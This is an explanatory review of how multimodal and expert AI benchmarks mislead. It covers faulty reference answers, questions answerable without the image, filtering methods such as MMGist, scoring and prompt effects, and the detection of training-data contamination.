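Every model scored higher on the corrected items than on the unchanged ones, and Grok scored almost twice as high on them. One possible explanation is that many of the faulty questions were never especially hard and passed the filter because their reference answers were wrong. The gap could also arise because the unchanged group still includes uncertain items, some of which probably have wrong answers. Zhai and colleagues also used model responses as evidence when checking and repairing questions, which could have pulled some corrections towards the answers that models tend to give.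 They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, though the gains were similar across developers.

The corrections also lowered calibration errors. GPT-5.2's fell from 45 to 36 overall and from 63 to 28 on the corrected items. Much of its apparent overconfidence on those items was confidence in answers that experts later accepted.

Among the items that did not pass the initial check, the reviewers could not tell whether roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities were correct. In mathematics and biology they usually could, and they found more than a third of the answers wrong.

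### What "hard" means in each benchmark

On GPQA, a hard question is one that needs specialist training, judged by how people with and without that training answer it. Many of the published examples take only a few steps once the test-taker recognises the right principle, which may be why models with broad knowledge improved so quickly on the benchmark.

HLE questions have no such common source of difficulty. Some need a long chain of mathematical reasoning. Others depend on rare knowledge, such as the pharmacy rule for how long an opened ampoule remains usable, or on a fact that the auditors could not find in the literature. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that questions may test trivia or very specific topics. The filter does not distinguish between these cases because it records only that the models failed. HLE also has no non-expert test like GPQA's, which could have shown whether a question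 needs expertise or only an unusual piece of information.

A higher HLE score can therefore mean better reasoning, wider recall or both. Artificial Analysis has replaced the original HLE in its overall index with HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions, half labelled reasoning and half knowledge. The revised set has 272 image questions, about twice the share in the original. Separate scores for the two halves would show where a model had improved, but a single combined score would not.

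The newest scores for the original HLE date from mid-2026, when Claude Fable 5 had about 53% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 46% on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, according to systems-analysis.ru. In early 2025, GPT-4o had scored 2.7%. Part of that rise is due to the filter, which had pushed the early models close to zero, so a new model of similar ability but with different weaknesses would have scored higher. But the filter can't explain a score above 50%, especially since wrong reference answers probably make 100% unattainable. Scale Labs, which hosts another HLE leaderboard, says that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed-ended scientific questions but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own.

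## Checking existing benchmarks question by question

Expert reviews like the audits of Humanity's Last Exam are slow and expensive. A cheaper way to look for bad questions is to run several models on every question, with and without its image, and compare which ones each model gets right. Researchers did this for dozens of image benchmarks in 2025 and 2026. They found that many questions can be answered without the image or no longer distinguish between models, but the share they report depends heavily on how they count.

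### Question-only tests and MMStar

Brown and colleagues trace blind tests back to VQA, a 2015 dataset of questions about photographs, whose paper also reported scores for models given only the question. Its successor, VQA v2, asks the same question about photographs with different answers, so the wording alone shouldn't be enough to answer it. Yet DatologyAI's *DatBench* (2026), an audit of 33 image datasets, reports that models can answer over 70% of VQA v2 from language alone.

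MMStar, a 2024 benchmark of 1,500 four-option questions, discarded candidates that language models answered correctly without the image, then selected the final set by hand. It has 250 questions in each of six categories, from coarse perception to mathematics.

Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, checked how well this worked by running three small models on MMStar with and without the images. On 303 items (20.2%), the three models together were exactly as accurate without the image as with it.

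The 303 ties make up a fifth of MMStar, but most of them are coincidence. With three models, the accuracy on an item can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so ties are common. To estimate how many would occur by chance, Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the blind results, pairing each item's score with the blind score of another item, and 17.0% of the items still tied. Only the remaining 3.2 percentage points are evidence that images fail to help on particular items. All three models were wrong both with and without the image on 164 of the 303 items, and all three were right without it on only 26.

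The excess was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6 points), and there was none in coarse perception. This fits the idea that models use background knowledge instead of the picture, though the data can't confirm it.

The audit also looked for wrong reference answers. On 134 items (8.9%), every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, and it wasn't the reference answer. Models tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens this as evidence of an error. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after shuffling. Degtiarev and colleagues therefore call the 134 items candidates for human review.

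### MMGist's three filters

Yuan and colleagues ran this kind of check on 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks, including AI2D, MathVista, MMMU and MMMU-Pro. They deleted items in three steps and released the rest as a new benchmark, MMGist.

| Filter | What it deletes | Items deleted | Items left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Items that five models answer correctly more than 50% of the time without the image (80% for yes/no items) | 9,465 | 13,785 |
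| Saturation | Items that 12 models answer correctly more than 90% of the time with the image | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| Defects | Items with a wrong reference answer, an ambiguous question or unreliable scoring | 1,569 | 7,262 |

In the first two steps, each model answered every item eight times. AI2D had the highest blind score of the 18 benchmarks, at 66.7%, and MMMU's was 51.2%.

Repeated lucky guesses probably caused some of the deletions, as with MMMU-Pro's filter. If five models each make one independent guess on a four-option question and stick to it, at least three will be right about 10% of the time.

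Before any filtering, 49.7% of the items had an average accuracy above 90%. The saturation filter removed 74.1% of the remaining items in CountBench, a test of counting objects, but none in ZeroBench, a set of visual puzzles designed to be too hard for current models.

The defect filter began with five rules that flagged 5,477 suspicious items. The rules flagged an item if, for example, no model answered it correctly, most answers agreed on an option other than the reference, or software couldn't extract an answer from most responses. Five strong models then judged each flagged item, and judged it again after seeing one another's verdicts. If at least three agreed on a defect, human experts made the final decision.

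For 695 of the original 23,250 items, none of the 12 models gave a correct answer. The researchers manually checked these and found defects in 27.8%, or about 193. So an item that every model fails is much more likely than average to be faulty, but most such items appear to be sound.

The items confirmed as defective make up 6.7% of the original pool but 17.8% of the items that reached the third filter. As in Humanity's Last Exam, removing the questions that models could solve raised the share of faulty ones, so anyone who filters a benchmark by difficulty needs to check the remaining items for errors, as Yuan and colleagues did.

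The researchers kept 31.2% of the items overall, including 96.0% of those from ZeroBench but only 15.7% of those from MMMU. If they started from MMMU's 900 validation items, about 140 are left, too few to measure performance in each of the 30 subjects.

### Lower scores, same ranking

The 27 models averaged 62.0% on the original pool and 41.7% on MMGist. Their ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The top three models kept their places, and 21 of the 27 moved by at most one place. The largest changes were for GPT-5, which fell from fifth to eighth, and Claude Haiku 4.5, from eighteenth to twenty-second.

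These results suggest that easy and image-free items had raised every model's score by a similar amount. As with MMMU and MMMU-Pro, the original scores were good enough for choosing between models but overstated how well the models performed, especially on expert knowledge. The average fell from 72.9% to 40.3% on MMMU and MMMU-Pro, but only from 31.1% to 22.5% on visual logic puzzles.

But part of the fall is automatic, because about 31% of the deleted items were removed for being too easy. So 41.7% isn't the models' true level either. An easy item can be a good test of whether a model has a basic skill, yet Yuan and colleagues include the easy items when they write that at least 68.8% of the pool suffers from some distortion.

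The 0.98 correlation is also weaker support for the filters than it looks. *DatBench* reports that even random subsets of a benchmark can often reproduce its ranking, and the models here range from very weak to very strong, as they do in the MMMU-Pro comparison.

Yuan and colleagues also report that MMGist improves discrimination between models by 78%. They measure this by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their mean. In the published scores, the standard deviation rose by only about 20%, from 9.6 to 11.5 points. The rest of the 78% comes from the lower mean score. MMGist also uses only 31% of the items, which increases sampling error by about 80%. The full pool is therefore probably still more reliable for comparing two closely matched models.

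The main argument for MMGist is that it saves compute. Running one mid-sized open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on all 18 benchmarks took 775 GPU hours. MMGist has 69% fewer items, and it separates models better than a random selection of the same size.

### Training on the test questions

A blind test identifies the questions a model can already answer from the text alone, but not those it could learn to answer from patterns in the benchmark. To find those, Brown and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on the text of some questions and tested it on the others, so that each question was scored by a version of the model that had not trained on it.

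That score is the item's bias score, $s(x)$. For a multiple-choice item, it is the probability that the trained model gives to the right option. For an item with a numerical answer, it measures how close the model's number is. A high score can come from patterns in the benchmark or from what the model knew before. To separate the two, the researchers subtract the score of the untrained model:

$$\Delta s(x) = s(x) - s_{\text{untrained}}(x).$$

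If the model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 before training on the other questions and 0.85 after, it must have learned something from them that helps with this one. If the probability is 0.90 both times, the model already knew the answer or could work it out from the text.

The 17.9-point gain on VSI-Bench came from template-based questions about the sizes, distances and numbers of objects in videos of rooms. The underlying score combines probabilities with closeness scores, so it isn't a percentage of correct answers. On MMMU, the model learned almost nothing from training.

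GPT-4o's blind score of 52.3% on MMMU therefore points to background knowledge. Brown and colleagues found further support for this by comparing versions of the image model LLaVA-OneVision with language components of three sizes. Blind scores rose with size on MMMU but stayed flat on VSI-Bench.

A simpler program showed where one of the patterns comes from. On VSI-Bench's object-size questions, nearly all of the program's predictive power came from the average size of that kind of object in the other questions. Dishwashers average 90.4 cm and hardly vary, so a model can get close by answering "90" without watching the video. Ceiling lights average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, so the average is little help. The researchers suggest dropping the dishwasher questions or choosing objects whose sizes vary more.

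They also tested whether deleting the exploitable items helps, using hand-written rules to remove 54% of VSI-Bench. For a video model trained on similar questions, the blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and the score with vision fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap between them, which shows how much vision adds, grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Deleting a random 54% of the items left the gap at 12.4, so the improvement came from the choice of items.

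LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 49.4% on MMMU with the images and 42.8% without them, a small difference. Deleting the 100 items with the highest $\Delta s(x)$ raised the difference from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range that random deletions produced.

The method can miss shortcuts. A small gain from training is only a lower bound on what a stronger text-only model could learn, and no text-only model can find shortcuts in the images.

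### Sorting items by the evidence they need

Blind tests leave out the image but not the question. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, tested both. They ran 14 models on items from ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench (a general test of image understanding) under four conditions: with the image and the question, with only the image, with only the question, and with neither. The answer options were always there. The researchers then sorted the items into four kinds:

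- **Redundant items**, where either the image or the question is enough. A ScienceQA item asks for the capital of Wyoming and shows a map with Wyoming highlighted.
- **Text-dominant items**, where the question is enough. An MMMU item asks which pathway produces oxaloacetate and shows a generic drawing of an amino acid. Anyone who knows biochemistry will choose the Krebs cycle.
- **Image-dominant items**, where the image and the options are enough. A ScienceQA item shows a brightly coloured kite and offers "colorful" and "sticky".
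- **Synergistic items**, where a test-taker needs both. A ScienceQA item asks which organism in a food web is the tertiary consumer.

To classify an item, the method estimates the probability that an average model answers it correctly with neither input ($p_0$), with only the image ($p_v$), with only the question ($p_t$) and with both ($p_{vt}$). It then calculates four scores, and the highest decides the label:

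$$\begin{aligned}
\text{redundant} &= \min(p_v, p_t) - p_0\\
\text{image-dominant} &= p_v - \max(p_t, p_0)\\
\text{text-dominant} &= p_t - \max(p_v, p_0)\\
\text{synergistic} &= p_{vt} - \max(p_v, p_t)
\end{aligned}$$

If the four probabilities for the food-web item were 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.85, the scores would be 0.05, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.50, so the item would count as synergistic.

Model responses alone can be misleading. If all the models are bad at reading graphs, an item that needs its graph will look as though the graph adds nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second source of evidence, which they call structure. A separate program estimates how much information the image and the text each carry about the answer, and how much they carry only in combination. This estimate is a starting assumption that the models' responses can correct, and it counts for less when the program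 is unsure.

To test the labels, human annotators answered 1,000 items from each benchmark, seeing only the image or only the question. A condition counted as sufficient if most of the five annotators answered correctly under it. The method's labels matched the human labels for 61.3% of items, compared with 25.0% for random labels and 55.8% for the best method that used only model responses. On MMMU, they matched for 54.8% of items.

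The added evidence helps, but the method still disagrees with people on almost four items in ten. Some of this disagreement comes from the human labels, because annotators agreed only moderately with one another (kappas of 0.56 for the image condition and 0.63 for the question condition). Whether the question is enough also depends on who is answering. Someone who has never studied biochemistry would need more than the text to answer the oxaloacetate item, but the drawing wouldn't help them either. The method's labels are good enough to describe a benchmark broadly, but deleting a particular item because of its label would be risky.

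### The case against deleting items

A question that models can answer without the picture may still be a good one, depending on what it is meant to test. The oxaloacetate question is a fair test of biochemistry, and MMMU is meant to measure college-level knowledge as well as perception. A blind score also shows only what a model can do without the picture, and the same model may well use the picture when it is there.

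The combined score is misleading when people read it as a measure of visual understanding. Reporting the blind score next to the ordinary one would fix much of the problem without deleting any questions.

In practice, the set of "bad" items also depends on which models select it. Brown and colleagues found that replacing Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, a model of similar size, changed about 40% of the 1,000 items with the highest $\Delta s(x)$. Their language model and their simpler program would have removed 1,132 items between them, but agreed on only 68. In the MMStar audit, the share of items on which the image added nothing ranged from 20.2% to 34.4%, depending on which of the three models Degtiarev and colleagues included. The excess over chance varied less, from 3.2 to 7.7 points.

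The measured share of items that models can answer without an image also depends on the definition used. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) puts it at over 15%, while MMGist's text-only filter removed 40.7%. *Seeing is Believing* also found questions whose wording gives the answer away. For example, asking what is unusual about the colour of a rose rules out red.

Filters can also disadvantage the models used for filtering, because they remove questions those models can answer. MMGist shows no consistent sign of this. Of the five models in its text-only filter, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell four places in the ranking and GPT-5 Mini fell two, but two rose and one kept its place. The bigger problem is that filters become outdated. Newer models answered nearly half of MMMU-Pro's questions correctly without the images, despite its filter.

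The most serious objection to deleting solved questions is that it favors obscure ones. Questions about rare facts survive this filtering along with questions that require hard reasoning, as in Humanity's Last Exam. MMGist's defect filter removes many mistakes but doesn't separate reasoning questions from trivia.

The filtering that produced MMGist also treats easy and hard items inconsistently. It removes items that nearly all models solve, because they can't distinguish between models, but keeps sound items that no model solves, which can't distinguish between them either. About 500 of the 695 unsolved items had no confirmed defect. If all of these were kept, they make up about 7% of MMGist.

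Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that newer models will saturate more items and suggest repeating the filtering with an updated panel. That would keep the test hard, but scores from different editions wouldn't be comparable. Models could improve a lot while their scores stayed the same, because each new edition would drop the items they had learned to solve. Tracking progress requires keeping some items that models have already solved.

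### Questions written to need the picture

Writing new questions can avoid some of these problems, but asking annotators for questions that need the image isn't enough. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) introduced PoVisLE, a test of Polish language and culture with 2,366 questions. Annotators had to write questions that nobody could answer from general knowledge alone, but models still answered some without the image, so the team rewrote or removed those.

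The blind scores were accordingly low. Qwen3.5-397B, the best model, got 65.9% of the multiple-choice items right with the full input and 29.1% without the image. But when Kołos and colleagues removed the question and left the image and the options, it still got 56.0%, and the other leading models scored between 39.5% and 53.0%. Guessing can't explain this, because an item counted as correct only if the model chose the right option in every rotation of the list, which would happen by chance 0.4% of the time. The models could often choose whichever option fitted the picture, and items that allow this depend on the image but test little beyond recognition.

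*DatBench* removed the options from AI2D's multiple-choice questions, and the average accuracy of its models fell from 77.6% to 40.5%. By the know-or-guess formula, the loss of lucky guesses accounts for only about 7.5 of those 37 points. Much of the rest is probably due to losing the options' help in narrowing down an answer. Some of it may be unfair, since a question can be unclear without its options and a scoring program can reject a correct answer that is worded differently.

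*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) combines open-ended answers with questions written to require the image or video. Its 522 tasks, 288 with an image and 234 with a video, are about things that a scene implies but doesn't show, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why a man stopped running after a bus. A model answers in its own words, and a second model checks the answer against a list of required points.

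GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the 25 models tested, scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. It gave a correct blind answer on all three attempts for only 4 of the 522 tasks, and its blind successes were concentrated on questions with two possible answers. In one, the model had to say whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the conductor. It correctly answered no and explained that the conductor was too far away, which it couldn't have known.

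The 6.6% is probably a little low, because the blind prompt included an instruction not to guess if information was missing. GPT-6 Astra was right at least once in three attempts on 67 tasks, or 13%, so it might score somewhat higher if it always guessed. Even then, vision would add far more than the 6.7 points it added for LLaVA-OneVision-7B on MMMU.

The test is also hard to criticize for rewarding obscure knowledge, because Guo and colleagues excluded questions that require calculation or specialist knowledge, and 20 human annotators scored 93.1%. Models fail these tasks and MMGist for different reasons. A model classified 8,573 wrong answers and attributed 53% to misreading what the scene shows, 41% to missing what it implies and only 5% to faulty reasoning. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors on MMGist, faulty reasoning was the largest category, at 41.5%, and misperception accounted for 22.8%.

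The test keeps background knowledge out of its scores by using questions that require little of it. For the same reason, it can't replace a science benchmark, where a question about a circuit diagram or a cell requires both background knowledge and reasoning about the image. Writing questions that require reasoning about an image takes a lot of work even for everyday scenes. Annotators drafted 3,466 tasks, and reviewers rejected all but 522, mostly because the answer was plainly visible or because people could reasonably disagree about it.

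## How test software, tools and public answers change scores

One model can earn very different scores on the same questions, depending on how testers run and mark the benchmark. *Learning to Look* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. It tested Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 425 MMMU validation questions using VLMEvalKit, a popular open-source test program. The model scored 8.9% with the default method of finding answers in its responses. Marking the same saved responses with different rules raised the score to 55.1%.

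### Finding the answer in the response

VLMEvalKit often marked Qwen3-VL-8B's responses wrong because it couldn't find the final choice in the model's long reasoning. Zhao and colleagues' rules look for the last explicit answer phrase, then for an option letter in bold, and then apply VLMEvalKit's rule to the last line. With these rules, the number of answers marked correct rose from 38 to 234.

MMMU's official rule, which picks a random option when no answer is found, would have given a third score. If the readable responses were about as accurate as the rest, VLMEvalKit found an answer in only about 69 of them. Random picks on the other 356 would have brought the score to around 30%.

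VLMEvalKit can match responses to answer options better than it does by default. Duan, Fang and colleagues (2024) explain in *VLMEvalKit* that the toolkit first looks for an exact match with an option and, if that fails, can ask a language model which option the response is closest to. Zhao and colleagues ran it without that second step. However, the language model might solve the question itself and credit the tested model with the answer. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), a test of reading text in images, therefore instructs its extractor not to infer missing answers.

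Extraction problems affect some models more than others. When Degtiarev and colleagues marked MMStar answers with both a language model and a simple letter search, the two methods disagreed on 229 answers, all from GPT-5 nano, which often replied in prose. A worse fault in an early version of their software filled in missing answers from the answer key. After they fixed it, the number of questions on which the models unanimously contradicted the key rose elevenfold.

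Scoring code can also change rankings. *ASTERISM* (2026) compares official scoring code with a rule-based scorer on the same responses from 21 models. Switching scorers raised some scores, lowered others, and reversed the order of some pairs of models. This is partly because some official code gives marks for how closely an answer's text resembles the reference, so a wrong answer with similar text can score higher than a right one in an unexpected format.

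The largest gap comes from a text-only test of knowledge about Taiwan, *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), where changing only the answer-extraction rules moved a score from 20.8% to 93.9%. For six weeks, its leaderboard marked models strictly if they followed the required answer format and leniently if they ignored it. The maintainers now publish strict and lenient scores side by side, along with the share of responses the software could read.

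### Prompts and test programs

Test programs differ in their prompts as well as their marking. VLMEvalKit lets a model use its own prompt for a benchmark. EvalScope's *VLM Benchmarks* gives a fixed prompt that tells the model to think step by step and end with a line containing the option letter. Some developers write their own software. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) explains that open-source programs may miss correct answers because of formatting, so its text-only scores come from an internal program. That is reasonable, but it could raise the model's scores relative to those of rivals tested with stricter software.

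LMMs-Eval, another widely used program, aims to test every model the same way. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *LMMs-Eval* that some researchers count an answer as correct if the model gives the right option the highest probability, while others require the model to write the right letter. The second method also tests whether the model follows the format. In LMMs-Eval's results, Qwen-VL-Chat scored 1.7% on RealWorldQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday photographs, while most models of its size scored above 55%. Because 1.7% is far below chance, it almost certainly reflects the format of the model's answers rather than its ability to interpret images.

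Zeng, Oiao and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, tested how answer format affects scores, using 500 questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to "yes" and "no", then repeated the test with the answers listed as options A and B. SmolVLM-256M, a very small model, scored 71.8% with yes/no answers and 51.6%, barely above chance, with lettered options. In an earlier run, swapping the two options changed its answer on 401 questions, so it was mostly choosing a letter whatever it stood for. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 85.2% and 87.0% in the two formats, a difference small enough to be noise.

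Stronger models are sensitive to wording too. Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, tried 61 prompts on ten models and found shifts in accuracy of up to 15%. Some of the prompts were deliberately unhelpful, such as one telling the model to act as a careless student, so the maximum overstates what ordinary variation would do. A fairer comparison is between the simplest prompt, which asks for the option letter directly, and the average over all the prompts after dropping the best and worst tenth. These are the scores on MMMU-Pro with the original options:

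| Model | Simplest prompt (%) | Trimmed average over prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-38B | 59.3 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.5 | 57.8 |

GPT-4o trails InternVL by almost six points with the simplest prompt, but their average scores are level. The MMMU-Pro paper, which kept the better of a direct and a chain-of-thought prompt, reports 64.7% for GPT-4o on the same questions.

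Sometimes two sources use different versions of the images. On AI2D, GPT-5 scores 97.1% in *Molmo2* (2026), a report on the Allen Institute's newer open models, and 89.5% in Duan and colleagues' results. GPT-5 mini scores 95.8% and 86.7%. The two sources give identical MMMU scores for both models, so a general difference in prompts or settings is unlikely. The label boxes probably explain the gap. *Molmo2* lists the older Molmo models with their transparent-box scores, and those models scored lower by about as much when the labels were covered.

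Other gaps are harder to explain. Duan and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 74.7% on MMMU's validation set, while Codesota's leaderboard lists it at 82%. GPT-5, at 81.8%, is seven points ahead of Gemini by the first figure and about level with it by the second.

Test setups also differ in less visible ways, such as how they handle images. Programs and models often shrink large images, which can make small labels unreadable. VLMEvalKit passes only the first image to models that accept just one, so these models answer MMMU's multi-image questions without seeing the other images.

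### Reasoning effort and tools

Many current models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. Artificial Analysis lists the setting beside the model's name. In late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra on "Max" and Gemini 4 Carbon on "Medium" tied at 89% on MMMU-Pro. The tie doesn't show how the two models would compare if given equal time or money.

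Long reasoning can also reach the output length limit before the model states an answer. *DRVEXO-4B-Unified* (2026), a report on a small speech and vision system, discloses such cases. The system answered 668 of MMMU's 900 validation questions correctly, or 74.2%. The 900 include two questions where the limit cut off the response and four where the reasoning never properly ended. Leaving those six out would have raised the score to as much as 74.7%.

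The report compares this result with the 66.6% that InternVL3.5-4B's developers published. Some of the lead may come from DRVEXO's long-reasoning mode. Of DRVEXO's responses, 455 came from an earlier stage and 445 were new. Combining runs like this is safe only if the choice of questions to repeat doesn't depend on which answers were wrong.

Tools are programs that a model can use during the test, and each one changes what the score measures. If a model can run code, a geometry question tests whether it can read the figure and set up the calculation, but not its arithmetic. If it can crop and enlarge the image, it can recover detail that it missed in the full image. That might have helped GPT-4o with the poll chart in MMMU-Pro, where it read the bars one place off. Scores with these tools are probably more useful to people who will use the model with them. Web search is harder to justify,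 because it could find the published answer to a benchmark question.

Seed2.1 scored 81.6% on MMMU-Pro without tools and 82.7% with them, according to ByteDance's model card, as cited by LLM Reference, a site that collects published scores. The gain is small, about 19 questions out of 1,730. If one answer in ten changed between right and wrong, the margin of error would be about 1.5 points either way, so the gain could be noise.

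Tool use could still affect a close comparison. The same site lists GPT-5.4 at 81.2% without tools. Seed2.1 leads it by 0.4 points if neither model uses tools, but by 1.5 points if a table shows Seed2.1's higher score. Model size matters much more. AnotherWrapper's *MMMU-Pro (No Tools)* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 mini and nano, two smaller versions of the model, at 76.6% and 66.1%.

### Test questions in the training data

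A model can also score well because it trained on the test questions. The answers to MathVista's testmini and MMMU's validation set are public, so a developer who collects training data from the web may include them by accident. Benchmarks can also share sources with training data. ScienceQA's questions come from IXL, so training on IXL exercises prepares a model for the benchmark even if the training data contains none of its test items.

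If a model's training data is available, researchers can search it for overlap with benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues compared LLaVA's training data with more than 20 benchmarks, including AI2D. For text, they looked for matching sequences of eight words or word pieces. For images, they converted each picture into a string of 32 codes and looked for eight matching codes in a row, about a quarter of the picture. They found identical images, similar images and questions built on the same pattern. Overlap exceeded 20% for several benchmarks, including ChartQA, a test about charts, and they confirmed that LLaVA had trained on those benchmarks' training sets.

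*Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) reports much higher figures. In the worst cases, 84.46% of a benchmark's images had a close match in the training data, and 33.13% of its items matched in both image and text. The image figure is weak evidence of inflated scores, because a close match may be a different picture, and even the same picture doesn't reveal the answer without its question. The figure for items matching in both is more worrying, though a model may not remember an item it saw once among millions.

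### Detecting contamination from a model's answers

Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, so they have to look for signs of memorization in the answers. They can shuffle the options, since a model that has memorized "B" will lose marks when the right answer moves. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024) reports that shuffling lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 5.3 points on ScienceQA's training questions and 2.4 points on its test questions. Only the drop on the test questions matters for the benchmark score, because the training questions are meant for training. Most models' scores on the test questions hardly changed.

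To test methods for detecting contamination, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, deliberately trained two open models on test questions. Most existing methods, including option shuffling, missed some of the contaminated models or gave inconsistent signals. Another method replaces the wrong options with answers to unrelated questions, which makes the test easier, and flags any model whose score falls. It missed all six contaminated versions of LLaVA-1.5.

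Park and colleagues' own method changes the picture so that a different option becomes correct. In one example, an image generator changes the speed limit on a road sign from 35 to 45. A model that reads the sign should still get the question right, while a model that memorized the old answer should get it wrong. They flag a model as contaminated if it scores lower on the edited questions than on the originals.

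| Model | Training on test questions | Original questions (%) | Edited questions (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, on MMStar | None | 62.0 | 78.2 | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, on MMStar | One pass, few parameters adjusted | 78.4 | 71.3 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, on MMStar | Three passes, whole language component | 99.0 | 56.0 | −43.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, on RealWorldQA | None | 52.1 | 56.4 | +4.3 |
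| LLaVA-1.5-7B, on RealWorldQA | One pass, mixed into 665,000 other examples | 51.8 | 50.0 | −1.8 |

The method works well when contamination is heavy. The last row is closer to what happens when a benchmark leaks into a large training set, but the evidence there is weak. The 1.8-point drop is eight of 440 questions, and the contaminated model scored no higher than the clean one on the original questions.

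The rule could also miss mild contamination. Clean models score much higher on the edited MMStar questions than on the originals, so a slightly contaminated model might gain less than a clean one would and still not be flagged.

This method is particularly hard to apply to science benchmarks. It needs questions whose answer depends on the picture, which rules out many MMMU items. Image generators also often get text and complex geometry wrong, so they can't reliably redraw a labelled diagram. Even on MMStar, only 495 of 1,500 edited questions were usable. The experiments cover open models that the researchers contaminated themselves, and don't show how contaminated any commercial model is.

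Keeping questions private is a more direct protection. Duan and colleagues now run a separate set of private benchmarks, and Kołos and colleagues took nearly 30% of PoVisLE's images from annotators' own collections. But outsiders can't check private questions for wrong answers the way FutureHouse checked Humanity's Last Exam. Zhang and colleagues propose regularly writing new questions from recent news, but this makes scores from different months hard to compare.

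### What a report needs to state

Published scores often come without the details needed to compare them. *Knowing the Answer Isn't Enough* (2025), a paper on faulty reasoning in image models, copies its baseline scores from VLMEvalKit's leaderboard. The paper adapts answer extraction to each model's output format and tests on MMMU's development and validation questions together, while the leaderboard uses only the validation questions. *ESC* (2026), a paper on self-correction, scores MathVista with rules alone, although the official code can also use a language model to extract answers. When a multiple-choice answer is unreadable, *ESC* picks a random option on MMMU but marks the answer wrong on another benchmark.

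Reports also vary in whether they average several runs. Ismithdeen and colleagues ran the open models three times on MMStar and found a standard deviation below 0.3 points. MMStar has only 1,500 questions, which gives a sampling error of about 1.3 points, so averaging more runs would do little to settle a close comparison.

Two scores are comparable only if the conditions match or the reader can tell how they differ. A report should therefore state:

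- the benchmark version, the split and the number of questions, including the number of options on MMMU-Pro and the type of label box on AI2D
- the exact model version, its reasoning effort and its limit on output length
- the full prompt, including any worked examples
- the largest image size the model received and how the program handled questions with several images
- which tools the model could use and whether it had web access
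- how the software extracted answers, what it did with unreadable ones and how many there were
- the number of runs, how the researchers combined them and the margin of error
- whether the model trained on the benchmark, its training set or questions from the same source

Publishing the raw responses would help even when some of these details are missing. Zhao and colleagues could correct the 8.9% without rerunning the model because they had saved its responses.
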